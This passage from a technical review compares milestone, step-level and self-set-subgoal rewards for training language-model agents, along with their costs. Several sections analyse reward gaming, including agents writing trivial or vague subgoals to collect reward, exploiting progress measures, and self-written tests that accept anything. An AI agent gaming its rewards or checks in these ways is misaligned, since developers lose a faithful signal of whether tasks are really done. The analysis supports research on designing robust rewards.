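| Fixed milestones from the 7B run | 27.6 | 54.4 | 41.0 |
| Fixed milestones from people | 28.4 | 55.6 | 42.0 |
| Adaptive milestones | 31.0 | 57.6 | 44.3 |
| **7B**, no reinforcement learning | 32.8 | 57.6 | 45.2 |
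| Outcome reward | 39.7 | 51.1 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o judges each step | 36.2 | 58.8 | 47.5 |
| Fixed milestones from people | 41.4 | 63.0 | 52.2 |
| Adaptive milestones | 44.0 | 61.1 | 52.6 |

For the 7B model, human and adaptive milestones look about equally good. On AndroidWorld, it completed 46 tasks with outcome reward, 48 with human milestones, and 51 with adaptive ones, and chance could easily produce a gap of three tasks. Zheng and colleagues write that ADMIRE, their adaptive method, beats fixed milestones "across all settings", but on MobileMiniWob++ the human milestones were ahead by about two tasks. When they raised the initial weight on milestones from 0.3 to 0.45, the adaptive version scored 63.3% on MobileMiniWob++, just above the human milestones.

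The largest gap between two rewards for the same model was for the 7B model on MobileMiniWob++, where training on outcomes lowered the score by 6.5 points and training with human milestones raised it by 5.4. Milestones may help an agent learn habits that carry over to new tasks. But the 3B model scored 55.6% with either reward, so the 7B result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

The experiment compares fixed lists written by people with GPT-4o lists that change, so it can't separate the effect of who wrote the lists from the effect of updating them. The annotators, like GPT-4o, were also told to list the essential steps in a successful attempt, in a prescribed format, so they were summarising a route that worked rather than planning the task from their own knowledge. People who chose their own format might have written quite different milestones.

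The lists transferred from the 7B run come closest to isolating the effect of the updates. GPT-4o wrote them in the usual way while the 7B model trained, and the 3B model then used the final versions unchanged. The 3B model had these milestones from the start, whereas an agent with adaptive milestones has to wait for its first success. Yet it completed four fewer AndroidWorld tasks with the transferred lists than with adaptive milestones, a difference small enough to be luck. The result fits Zheng and colleagues' explanation that milestones work best when they keep up with the agent's own behaviour, and they found the same pattern in a case study of one note-deleting task.

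The transferred milestones apparently added nothing to outcome reward. The agent trained with them gained an average of 5.9 points over the untrained model, which Zheng and colleagues describe as a decent gain, but training with outcome reward alone gained 6.1.

They also report that ADMIRE helps most on hard tasks, where the 7B model succeeded 19.0% of the time with ADMIRE, 9.5% with outcome reward, and 14.3% before training. Those percentages are consistent with four, two, and three successes out of 21 tasks. The breakdown by difficulty doesn't quite agree with the main results, because it shows ADMIRE at least 6 points ahead of outcome reward on easy, medium, and hard tasks, but its overall lead is only 4.3 points.

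ADMIRE also improved a 1.5-billion-parameter text model in ALFWorld and WebShop. With GRPO, success rose from 75.8% to 78.1% on ALFWorld's household chores and from 50.0% to 57.0% on WebShop. With two related training methods, RLOO and DAPO, success on ALFWorld rose by more than 8 points.

### Comparing actions taken from the same state

An agent can learn from its successes without any written milestones. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduced GiGPO, which relies on the fact that several attempts at one task often pass through the same state. If two attempts reach the same search page and choose different products, their results give some evidence about which choice was better.

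GiGPO first gives each action a *return*, the sum of the rewards that followed it, with later rewards counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is the discount. GiGPO then collects all the actions that the agent took from the same state and compares each return with their average:

$$A^{S} = \frac{R_t - \text{mean}(\text{returns from the same state})}{F}$$

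$F$ is either the standard deviation of those returns or 1. GiGPO adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the whole attempt.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a search page in WebShop. In one attempt, the agent opens the second product, sees that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first product, and buys it. In another, it clicks "Next Page" and never finds the right item. If $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the purchase earns 1, these are the values for the three clicks, with $F$ set to 1:

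| Click on the search page | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First product | 0.95 | +0.35 |
| Second product | 0.86 | +0.26 |
| Next Page | 0 | −0.60 |

The ranking is sensible, but choosing the wrong product still gets a positive advantage because the agent later recovered. With only two attempts, a mistake in a successful attempt can be rated above a reasonable choice in a failed one.

GiGPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate on ALFWorld from 72.8% with GRPO to about 86%, averaged over three runs. On WebShop, the rate rose from 56.8% to between 65.0% and 67.4%, depending on $F$. The ALFWorld gain is much larger than ADMIRE's gain with GRPO. The two papers report slightly different GRPO scores, so their set-ups weren't identical, but GiGPO's results show that an agent's attempts can provide useful signals without milestones written by GPT-4o.

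GiGPO has two important limits. Like GRPO, it learns nothing from a group of failures if the only reward comes at the end. It also needs states to recur. In ALFWorld, more than 65% did, partly because the agent kept returning to the same states early in training. On a phone, even a change in the time shown on the clock can prevent a match, and if no states match, GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar states as well as identical ones, but left that to later work.

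Tang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter phone agent with GiGPO in *ClawGUI*. It completed 17.1% of 117 tasks, compared with 14.5% for an agent trained with GRPO, a difference of three tasks. Only the GiGPO agent also received a language-model judge's score for every step, so even a larger gap wouldn't show that GiGPO's grouping helped.

### Measuring the distance to a success

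GiGPO gives a failed attempt no credit for reaching a promising state. GraphGPO, the method in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026), does so by joining all the attempts in a group into a map of states and the moves between them. It then rewards each move according to how close it brings the agent to success:

$$r = c\,\gamma^{\,d}$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of steps from the new state to a successful end, and $c$ sets the scale. With the values that Qian and colleagues use, $c = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, a move that completes the task earns 10, one that ends a single step away earns 2, and one that ends two steps away earns 0.4. If one attempt opens the GitLab to-do list and then the right item, the map shows that the list is one step from success. Another attempt that reaches the list and then picks the wrong line gets credit for reaching the list.

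*Back to the Definition* (2026), which proposes a rival method, notes that this approach assumes good actions shorten the distance to the goal. Qian and colleagues object that distance often doesn't separate good actions from bad ones. In early GraphGPO training, 54.4% of pairs of actions from the same state in ALFWorld and 72.7% in WebShop had equal distances. Two states can also be equally far from success on the map even though attempts through one usually succeed and attempts through the other usually fail.

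### Milestones and traps in MileGPO

MileGPO keeps the distance reward and adds milestones to break these ties. Any state in a successful attempt is a candidate, except the final one. Its score is

$$S(v) = \max\bigl(p(v) - p,\ 0\bigr) + m(v) + 0.25\,C(v)$$

Here $p$ is the success rate of the whole group, $p(v)$ is the success rate of the attempts that visited state $v$, and $m(v)$ is the share of successful attempts that visited $v$. $C(v)$ measures how many different moves lead into or out of $v$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

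Suppose three of eight attempts at the GitLab task succeed. All eight pass through the front page. Four reach the to-do list, including the three successes. One of the successful attempts also makes a pointless trip from the list to the user's profile page and back. Without the last term, the scores are:

| Page | Attempts | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front page | 8 | 3 | 0 + 1 = 1.00 |
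| To-do list | 4 | 3 | 0.38 + 1 = 1.38 |
| Profile page | 1 | 1 | 0.63 + 0.33 = 0.96 |

The to-do list has the highest score. Under McGovern and Barto's calculation, the one failed attempt that reached the list would have ruled it out, but here that attempt only lowers $p(v)$ to 75%. However, the profile page scores almost as high as the front page just because a successful attempt happened to include the profile page.

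*Traps* are states that appear only in failed attempts, either in several attempts or repeatedly in one. If the agent opened GitLab's help pages in two failed attempts, those pages could become a trap. The agent receives a bonus for an action that moves it closer to a milestone and a smaller penalty for one that moves it closer to a trap. It loses nothing by moving away from a milestone, so it can leave and earn the bonus again on its return. MiRA's progress reward largely prevents this because it falls when progress falls.

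Qian and colleagues add two safeguards against coincidences. The first, reliability weighting, makes the bonus proportional to the milestone's score, so moving toward the profile page earns about 30% less than moving toward the list. The second checks whether entering the state was progress, based on whether the move shortened the distance to success and whether attempts that made the move did better than attempts that made a different move from the same state. In the GitLab example, going from the list to the profile page increases the distance from one step to two, which is enough to discard the profile page under the ALFWorld settings. The check also discards the front page, because the attempts start there and no move into it counts as progress.

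To find out how much each part contributes, Qian and colleagues trained versions without the safeguards. The ALFWorld figures are for 134 tasks unlike those in training:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 90.2% | 76.2% |
| GraphGPO | 91.5% | 74.8% |
| MileGPO, milestones and traps with equal weights | 89.7% | 73.8% |
| MileGPO with reliability weights | 90.9% | 77.2% |
| Full MileGPO | 94.6% | 78.6% |

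Adding every candidate milestone with equal weight produced slightly lower scores than GraphGPO, which has no milestones. Appearing in a successful attempt therefore seems to be weak evidence that a state matters. With reliability weights, the method did better on WebShop but still no better than GraphGPO on ALFWorld. Only the version with both safeguards beat GraphGPO on both benchmarks.

In a second test, Qian and colleagues examined ties directly, using 569 pairs of moves from GraphGPO's WebShop attempts. The moves in each pair started from the same state and had equal credit, but one came from a successful attempt and the other from a failed one. Milestones with equal weights ranked the successful move higher in 17.0% of pairs, and reliability weights increased this to 26.5%. The remaining pairs include those that stayed tied and any that the method ranked the wrong way round. The test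 didn't include the second safeguard. It also treated every move from a successful attempt as the better one, which the shirt purchase shows is often untrue.

The differences in success rate are less certain than they look. Qian and colleagues trained each version once and tested it three times, so their error margins leave out the variation between training runs. MileGPO's lead over GraphGPO on ALFWorld is about four tasks. On WebShop, MileGPO's 78.6% is 3.8 points above their own GraphGPO run but no higher than the original GraphGPO result. Qian and colleagues also used different settings for the second safeguard in the two environments, so a developer would probably have to tune it for a new kind of task.

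MileGPO finds new milestones for each group of attempts, whereas ADMIRE keeps milestones from earlier successes. If all eight attempts in a group fail, MileGPO has no milestones and no distances to a success. By its formulas, it can still identify traps, because every state then appears only in failures, and states that the agent revisits often can score high enough to count as traps. This would discourage going in circles, but it could also penalise a return to WebShop's search page, which is often the right move after opening the wrong product.

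Successful attempts may also become less informative as training goes on. Feng and colleagues ran eight attempts per task in their ALFWorld experiment. Late in training, most groups of matching states contained six to eight actions, so they conclude that the agent was behaving in much the same way in all eight attempts. An agent that always uses the to-do list never succeeds without it, so its attempts can't show that the list is optional. Milestones taken from those attempts will include the list, and rewarding them further reinforces its use.

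## Agents that set their own milestones and are rewarded for reaching them

An agent can also write its own milestones, before or during an attempt. This requires no annotator, demonstration or earlier success. But an agent rewarded for reaching goals it chose can maximize its reward by choosing easy ones. Researchers have found several ways to weaken that incentive, though few have trained language-model agents to reach subgoals the agents wrote themselves.

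### Three arrangements

Sometimes the user supplies the task and the agent splits it into subgoals. For example, an agent asked to open the first item in the GitLab to-do list might write "find the to-do page" and work on that until it decides to move on.

In other systems, the agent invents the whole task. It might explore GitLab, write the instruction "mark every to-do item from the website project as done", and write a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded.

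A developer can also have one part of a system set goals and another pursue them, each with its own reward. A single language model can do both jobs if its prompt specifies which one to do, so this arrangement can overlap with the other two.

An agent that is rewarded for reaching milestones it wrote itself may have a strong incentive to write easy ones. A separate planner, such as the one in MiRA, has no such incentive because it receives no reward when the agent reaches a milestone.

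### Why easy goals pay

Suppose an agent writes four subgoals for the GitLab task. Each earns 0.1, and opening the right item earns 1. A useful list would be to log in, reach the to-do list, find the top item, and open it. A trivial list would be to load the site, look at the page, find a menu, and think about the to-do list. With invented success rates, the rewards might be:

| Subgoals | Task success | Subgoals reached in a success | Subgoals reached in a failure | Average reward |
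|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 30% | 4 | 2 | 0.56 |
| Trivial | 20% | 4 | 4 | 0.60 |

The agent gets more reward with the trivial list, even though it completes the task less often. If it could write ten trivial subgoals instead of four, reaching all ten would bring as much reward as completing the task.

A smaller subgoal reward would fix the averages in the table, but it wouldn't help in a GRPO group where every attempt fails. The size of the reward cancels out in such a group, as it does for other milestones, so attempts with the trivial list would still score higher than the others.

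Goals can be too easy in different ways. "Load the site" takes one action. "Think about the to-do list" is so vague that a judge might accept almost any text. "Be logged in" is already satisfied if the browser starts signed in. Goals that are already satisfied are the simplest to remove. *ProCredit* (2026) measures progress as the share of a task's checks that pass, and includes only checks that fail before the agent acts. The same rule would remove "be logged in", but it would keep "load the site" if the browser started on a blank page.

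### Paying only for final success

Developers can remove the incentive by giving no reward for subgoals. In *HiPER*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a subgoal and an action on every turn. Before each action, the model either keeps its current subgoal or switches to a new one. Training uses only the environment's reward for the task.

HiPER divides the credit for that reward among the subgoal, the action, and the decision to keep or switch. For the last of these, the advantage is

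$$A^{\text{switch}} = (q-\beta)\,(V_{\text{new}}-V_{\text{old}})$$

Here $q$ is 1 if the model switched and 0 if it kept the subgoal, and $\beta$ is the probability it gave to switching. $V_{\text{new}}$ is the estimated future reward if the model writes a new subgoal, and $V_{\text{old}}$ is the estimate if it keeps the old one. If $V_{\text{new}}$ is 0.6, $V_{\text{old}}$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.25, switching has an advantage of +0.15 and keeping the old subgoal has an advantage of −0.05.

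Peng and colleagues also gave the subgoal format to agents trained with other methods. These are success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld's household chores:

| Training method | Without written subgoals | With written subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | not applicable | 95.3% |

HiPER builds on PPO, which uses a learned estimate of future reward instead of GRPO's group average. Writing subgoals added 13 points to PPO without any special credit for them, and HiPER's way of dividing credit added another 14. HiPER's lead over GiGPO with subgoals is much smaller, and their margins of error overlap.

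An agent trained this way gains nothing from easy subgoals, but it has little reason to stick to the ones it writes. Peng and colleagues report that the agent switched subgoals less often after an early period of exploration and did not end up switching on every turn. Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, found less stable behaviour when they ran the released HiPER code with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. At the end of training, the agent dropped a subgoal after a single turn on 55% of all turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop, and a subgoal that short does little more than describe the next action.

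STAC subtracts up to 0.1 from the advantage of a switching decision if the agent drops a subgoal after one turn or keeps it too long, with eight turns as a guide. Early switches fell to 7% and 15% of turns. At each run's best checkpoint, the success rate rose from 83.3% to 91.4% on ALFWorld and from 61.4% to 69.3% on WebShop.

With three runs per method, these differences are barely statistically significant. By the end of one HiPER run, the program couldn't parse most of the output, which may explain part of the gap. The larger models that Peng and colleagues trained may keep subgoals for longer. STAC's penalty depends only on how long a subgoal lasts, so an agent can avoid it by keeping a useless subgoal for three turns.

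Rewarding only final success also brings back the problem that milestones were meant to solve, because when every attempt in a group fails, none earns a reward. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues repeated the WebShop experiment with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that completed 0.3% of tasks before training. It completed 0% after training with HiPER, GRPO or GiGPO, and about 15% after training with STAC. Steadier subgoals may therefore help an agent reach its first successes, but the experiment doesn't show how.

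### Different rewards for setting and reaching goals

A developer can reward subgoals without tempting the goal-setter by giving the two jobs different rewards. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, did this in a system called GLIDER. The same language model works at two levels, and a short prompt tells it which level to work at. The upper level writes a subtask $g$, and the lower level chooses actions for the next $c$ steps. Their rewards are

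$$R_{\text{upper}}=\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1}r_i, \qquad R_{\text{lower}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the action completes } g\\0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $r_i$ is the environment's own reward at step $i$. For a task that involves boiling water, the upper level might write "go to the kitchen". The lower level earns 1 on arrival, even if the water never boils. A pointless subtask such as "stay where you are" would be easy money for the lower level, but the upper level would earn nothing from it and would have used up some of the available steps.

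The GLIDER paper says that the observation shows when a subtask is complete, so nobody has to design a checker. This works when the subtask is to reach the kitchen and the text environment names the current room, but the observation would not show whether an agent had reviewed a GitLab to-do list.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division of rewards in its method, STEP-HRL. On unfamiliar tasks, STEP-HRL with a 7-billion-parameter model scored 97.0 in ALFWorld, compared with 74.8 for GLIDER, and 75.2 in ScienceWorld, compared with 65.1 for GLIDER.

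These gains are weak evidence that rewarding self-set subgoals helps. STEP-HRL also replaces the agent's long history with a short running summary, and Zhen and colleagues report that its imitation stage alone beat earlier methods. The first subtasks also came from another language model, DeepSeek, which wrote them from expert trajectories. The agent learned to imitate them before reinforcement learning began.

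*HERAKLES* (2025) describes a related design in which a language model picks subgoals and a separate lower-level policy is rewarded for reaching the current one. The subgoals come from the same set as the full tasks, so the agent can practise a goal separately and later use it as a step in a longer task.

These systems are the closest published matches to an agent that writes subgoals during an attempt and trains on reaching them. There is little evidence about whether such agents game their own subgoals. No case seems to be well documented, but this is only weakly reassuring because GLIDER and STEP-HRL learn mostly from fixed collections of recorded attempts, which give the agent little chance to discover a trivial goal and collect its reward repeatedly.

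### Goals at the edge of ability

Another remedy is to reward the goal-setter for goals that are difficult but not impossible for the agent. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017) trained two policies, Alice and Bob, that take turns controlling the same agent. Alice sets a task by carrying it out. In one version, the environment then resets and Bob has to reach the state where Alice stopped. In the other, Bob has to undo what Alice did.

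If Alice takes $t_A$ steps and Bob takes $t_B$, their rewards are

$$R_B=-\gamma t_B, \qquad R_A=\gamma\max(0,\;t_B-t_A)$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant that sets the size of the rewards. If Bob fails, $t_B$ counts as the step limit minus $t_A$. Here is how this could work on a copy of GitLab that a developer can reset, with a limit of 30 steps and $\gamma$ set to 1:

| What Alice does | Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward |
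|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the front page | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Opens the to-do list | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Filters the list by project | 4 | Fails, counts as 26 | 22 |
| Changes a deeply buried setting | 12 | Fails, counts as 18 | 6 |

Alice earns nothing for a task that Bob can do as quickly as Alice can, and earns the most for the shortest task that Bob can't yet do. Once Bob learns to filter the list in four steps, that task also earns nothing, so Alice has to find another. Each goal is a particular state, so it can't be vague. In the version with resets, Alice has also just shown that the task can be done.

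Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that, in a simple enough environment, this contest can settle only when Bob knows the fastest way between any two states. If Alice were still earning a reward on some task, Bob would be slower than Alice on it and could improve. If Bob were slow on a task that Alice never set, Alice could earn a reward by setting it. The argument assumes a finite number of states, actions with predictable results, and starting points that cover the whole environment. It does not prove that training will settle.

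None of the experiments used language models. In a corridor with 25 positions, where each policy was a lookup table, a goal-setter that moved at random helped Bob at first but later limited Bob's progress because it never set long trips. A trained Alice kept making the tasks harder, and Bob learned about as well as an agent with a bonus for visiting rarely seen positions. In a maze with a key, a door and a light switch, Bob learned to reach a flag in far fewer episodes than an agent that practised only that task. The comparison doesn't count the self-play episodes because they use no outside reward, but they would still take time on a slow website.

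Developers can't reset most live websites, and an agent can't undo a message once someone has read it. Alice's reward also depends only on how hard a task is for Bob, so she may earn more by choosing an obscure settings page than the to-do list, even if no user will ever ask for that page.

### Measuring learning progress

Difficulty is a poor guide when many goals are impossible, because an agent can fail at them forever. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, choose goals on which the agent's success rate is changing. Their measure, absolute learning progress, is

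$$\text{ALP}(g)=\bigl|C_{\text{now}}(g)-C_{\text{earlier}}(g)\bigr|$$

where $C(g)$ is the estimated chance that the agent achieves goal $g$. If the agent can open GitLab's front page 99% of the time, and could do so earlier, that goal scores 0. Opening an item on an empty to-do list also scores 0, because the chance stays at zero. If the agent's success at filtering the list has risen from 20% to 45%, that goal scores 0.25, so the agent practises it more often.

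It is impractical for the agent to keep testing itself on thousands of goals, so MAGELLAN trains a copy of the agent's language model to predict success from a goal's wording. Practice on one goal then also updates the predictions for similar goals.

Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text game where an agent picks up objects, grows plants, and uses them to raise animals. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80% were impossible, for example because the scene contained no water. Only 0.1% involved raising a carnivore, the hardest kind of goal. Within 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help that reached 90% success in every category. A method that used categories written by experts learned faster, partly because the experts had put all the impossible goals in one category.

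In this experiment, learning progress determines which goals the agent practises, but the reward is still 1 for achieving the goal and 0 for failing. Rewarding progress itself would create a new loophole, because the formula counts forgetting as progress too. An agent whose success rate fell from 60% to 40% would score 0.20, and it could score another 0.20 by returning to 60%.

MAGELLAN also leaves open how an agent should invent goals, because the environment supplied both the goals and the tests for success. Gaven and colleagues used a model with only 248 million parameters, and they advise against generalising the results to real-world settings.

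### Tasks that come with tests and solutions

An agent that invents its own task also has to define success. In *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) require the agent to write that definition in code. A language model acting as "challenger" first tries out the available tools, such as a shop's order database. It then writes a task with four parts: an instruction, a program that tests the result, a sample solution, and three examples of failure. The system keeps the task only if the test accepts the solution and rejects all three failures.

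To see what each part contributes, Zhou and colleagues generated tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each version, one of them manually checked 50 attempts at tasks in a simulated shop. A *false positive* is an attempt that earned the reward without doing what the instruction asked, such as returning an order instead of exchanging it. A *false negative* is an attempt that earned nothing because the task was impossible, such as returning an order that didn't exist.

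| Parts of the task | Proposed tasks that passed the filters | Result of the hand check |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and test | 47.7% | Many false negatives |
| With a sample solution | 9.5% | Fewer false negatives, more false positives |
| With failure examples as well | 5.2% | No false positives, still many false negatives |

The sample solution increased false positives because tests that accept anything are more likely to pass the filter. Suppose that 5 out of 100 tests accept anything, and the other 95 are sound but come with a working solution only 5% of the time. About ten tasks would pass the filter, and half of them would have a useless test. The failure examples are meant to catch such tests.

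Finding no false positives in 50 attempts is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Most of the remaining false negatives came from incomplete instructions. For example, "return one of my latest orders" doesn't specify which order the test expects. If the agent happens to pick that order, training reinforces a lucky guess.

The filters are also expensive. At a pass rate of 5.2%, a developer needs more than 15,000 proposals to get 800 tasks, the number that Zhou and colleagues used in their main experiment. The same 8-billion-parameter model wrote the tasks and attempted them, and training used only the attempts that passed their tests. Here are its success rates on existing benchmarks in four environments. PAE is an earlier method in which the model proposes tasks without exploring first and then judges its own attempts:

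| Environment | Before training | PAE | Self-Challenging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 20.3% | 27.6% | 31.8% |
| Web browsing | 16.2% | 14.0% | 44.9% |
| Retail service | 8.9% | 9.8% | 13.0% |
| Airline service | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Average | 12.0% | 12.9% | 23.5% |

The average almost doubled, but web browsing accounted for more than 60% of the gain, and the agent still failed most customer-service tasks. In the calculation environment, training on 200 tasks slightly lowered test scores, no matter how many attempts the agent made at each one, while training on 800 tasks raised them steadily.

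This experiment doesn't test whether an agent would learn to write easy tasks for itself, because the challenger stayed fixed throughout and earned no reward. It could make mistakes but had no incentive to cheat. If it were rewarded whenever the agent succeeded, the filters would be only a partial defence. A task such as "Open the GitLab front page" could pass them with a sound test, a working solution and three genuine failures, and still teach the agent almost nothing.

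Some kinds of work are also hard to test with code. *Reward Engine* (2026) deals with open-ended tasks, such as writing a weekly report, for which the agent drafts its own checks. One flawed report gives a completion rate of 92% when the source data gives 78%, and a check that only confirms the file exists would accept it. *Reward Engine* therefore requires the agent to try its checks on labelled examples of bad work before relying on them. If the agent repairs a check, the new version must still judge the earlier examples correctly. These trials help only with mistakes that resemble the examples, and the correct labels have to come from outside the check.

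### The case for self-set goals, and the case against

The main advantage of letting an agent set its own milestones is that it isn't tied to an annotator's route. It can write subgoals for the to-do list in one attempt and for a notification in the next, and earn credit for both. However, an agent that began by imitating subtasks from expert trajectories, as in STEP-HRL, may keep writing subgoals that follow the expert's route.

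Self-set goals can also become harder as the agent improves, whereas a fixed list stops being useful once every attempt completes it. Alice has to find new tasks as Bob improves, and MAGELLAN's agent moved from picking up objects to raising carnivores. But goals don't automatically get harder. MAGELLAN could choose only from the goals it was given, and the fixed challenger in Zhou and colleagues' work could not make its tasks harder as the agent learned.

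The strongest objection is that the goals may drift away from what the user wants. *SCOPE* (2025) illustrates the possible damage with an agent that plays a text game using subgoals from a language model. When the experimenters changed a quarter of the item names so that the subgoals no longer matched the game, the agent's success rate fell to 9%, compared with 28% for an agent with no subgoals. Vague subgoals that still matched the game did much less harm. The experimenters caused the mismatch on purpose, so the result shows how much harm drift can do, but not how often it happens.

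An agent can set its own milestones while the user's task still controls the final reward. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes such an agent in Craftax, a survival game. During an attempt, the agent can switch to any other goal for 32 steps at a time, but it earns a reward only for the goal assigned at the start. Switching to a goal that doesn't help with the assigned one wastes steps. The drawback is that an agent that never achieves the assigned goal earns nothing for its progress.

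An agent that invents whole tasks has no user request to guide its training. Zhou and colleagues report benchmark gains showing that practice on invented tasks can still carry over to tasks written by people. But their agent mostly improved at skills specific to each environment, and it learned less from its own tasks than from tasks known to be sound. To detect drift, a developer therefore still needs a set of real requests, each with a test that the agent did not write.

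## What each source covers and what it costs

A language model can write milestones for a few cents per task, while a person might take half an hour. Someone also has to build an environment where the agent can practise, and a program, a model or a person has to check every attempt. With checking included, milestones that are cheap to write can cost more overall than ones that are expensive to write.

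| | People | Planner | Expert demonstrations | Agent's own successes | The agent itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed before training | Someone who knows the task or the environment | A capable model, ideally with a view of the site | At least one recording per task | An agent that sometimes succeeds | For invented tasks, an environment with tools |
| Tasks reached | 69% of a sample of web tasks | Any task that a user can describe | Only recorded tasks | 92.7% by the end of training | Any assigned task; 5.2% of invented tasks pass the filters |
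| Valid routes reached | Those the author thinks of | 60% of successes complete every subgoal | Those the experts took | Those the agent has found and the list reflects | Any route the agent plans |
| Signal on failed attempts | From the first checkpoint | From the first subgoal | From the first key state | None until the first success | Only if subgoals earn reward |
| Who pays, and when | Developer pays staff before training | Developer pays model fees before training | Developer pays experts before training | Developer pays model fees during training | Developer pays for extra computing throughout |
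| If the environment changes | Repair checkpoints by hand | Run the planner again | Record again | Wait for new successes | Replace tests for invented tasks |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the sources. The 69% is the share of sampled tasks that Pan and colleagues managed to annotate, or 79% if expired tasks are excluded. The 60% is MiRA's recall, which reflects both the checker's mistakes and routes the planner missed. The 92.7% is the share of tasks that ADMIRE's agent had solved at least once. The 5.2% is a share of proposals, and a developer can always generate more. BEACON's 82% is the share of training data that provided a useful signal.

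### What human work costs

Xu and colleagues spent 3,000 person-hours on their simulated company, an average of about 17 hours for each of its 175 tasks. Checkpoints took only part of that time, because the same people also created company data and wrote scripts to set up the agent's workspace, but the paper doesn't report how large that part was. It does say that some of the more complex tasks took over 10 hours each to design, build and verify. The 17-hour average would be oddly high if it covered only that work, so the total probably includes a good deal of shared work on the company itself.

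A developer needs an environment whichever source writes the milestones, so its cost belongs in a separate budget.

*Memento No More* (2025) gives a better idea of how long experts take to produce a short piece of text. Experts wrote hints to correct mistakes that an agent kept making. They already knew the kind of task, but each hint still took about 19 minutes, or 7.6 hours for 24 hints. Only two of the 19 minutes went to writing. The experts spent five minutes reading a failed attempt, and most of the remaining time finding the same mistake in other attempts and checking that the hint corrected it. A checkpoint is also just a line or two of text, so most of the time needed to produce one is probably spent understanding the task and testing the check.

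Demonstrations take much longer. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) reports on 850 recordings of people using desktop programs. The average recording lasts about 12 minutes, but a professional annotator took four hours to design the task and record it, and reviews raised the total to 7.15 hours. The project took three times as long as the vendor had estimated because calibrating the reviewers added rounds of review.

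Even then, reviewers couldn't settle their doubts about 327 of the recordings, and Lù and colleagues kept only 523 as successes. That is more than 11 hours per usable recording. Ordinary demonstrations should take less time, because these annotators had to design tasks in nearly identical pairs to test whether judge models notice small differences. But the high rejection rate suggests that a developer shouldn't assume a recording shows a success just because an expert made it.

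Checkpoints for live websites also need upkeep. At the rate that Pan and colleagues observed over three months, about 13% of tasks would need repair each year. Because a repair takes about half as much work as the original annotation, annual upkeep would cost 6% or 7% as much as annotating all the tasks did.

### Why checking can cost more than writing

A developer can write a milestone once, but may have to check for it at every step of every attempt. In each round of ADMIRE's training, the agent makes 32 attempts of up to 20 steps. GPT-4o writes or revises at most four milestone lists per round, one for each task, while a model that judges every step may have to answer 640 questions. Zheng and colleagues measured the average time per epoch, which seems to mean one such round, over 150 epochs:

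| Reward | Seconds per epoch | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 167 | |
| Milestones checked with embeddings | 188 | 13% |
| GPT-4o judges every step | 388 | 133% |

Over 150 epochs, milestones added a little under an hour to training and the judge added more than nine hours.

That judge decided whether each action was helpful, so the comparison is between two kinds of reward. Zheng and colleagues also compared embeddings with GPT-4o for checking milestones. They collected 500 pairs, each with a milestone and a description of an action, and labelled by hand whether the two matched. Embeddings were right on 81.3% of pairs and took 11 seconds, while GPT-4o was right on 85.4% and took about 780 seconds.

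At those speeds, 640 checks would take 14 seconds with embeddings and almost 17 minutes with GPT-4o answering one question at a time. The judge added less than four minutes to each epoch, so it probably handled many steps at once. A developer can save more time by running more checks in parallel, but would still pay for every check.

The embeddings may be slightly less accurate in practice, because Zheng and colleagues chose the similarity threshold that worked best on these same 500 pairs. They argue that requiring milestones in order makes up for some of the errors, because the checker compares each action only with the next milestone. But if the checker misses a milestone, the agent can't earn credit for any later one until some action matches the missed one.

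People are too slow to check attempts during training. *Counsel* (2026) reports that annotators took 20 to 30 minutes to review an agent's attempt and the errors a judge model had flagged in it. At that speed, one round of 32 attempts would take more than 10 hours.

Newer models are better judges than GPT-4o, but they aren't free. Lù and colleagues asked models to decide whether each recording completed a given instruction. With the commercial models, this cost between 9 and 66 cents per recording, with a median length of 121 steps. The table shows their *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing would score 50%:

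| Judge | Cost per recording | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $0.40 | 92.6% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.11 | 91.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.66 | 94.6% | 76.0% |

The cheapest of these judges is almost as good as the others on easier cases but much worse on harder ones. An open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, scored 77.6% on the harder cases when given the whole recording at once, and a developer can run it without paying a fee per recording. These figures are for judging whole tasks, so accuracy on individual milestones may differ.

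### A budget for 1,000 tasks

The following budget assumes that the environment already exists. Wages, working times and processor prices are illustrative assumptions:

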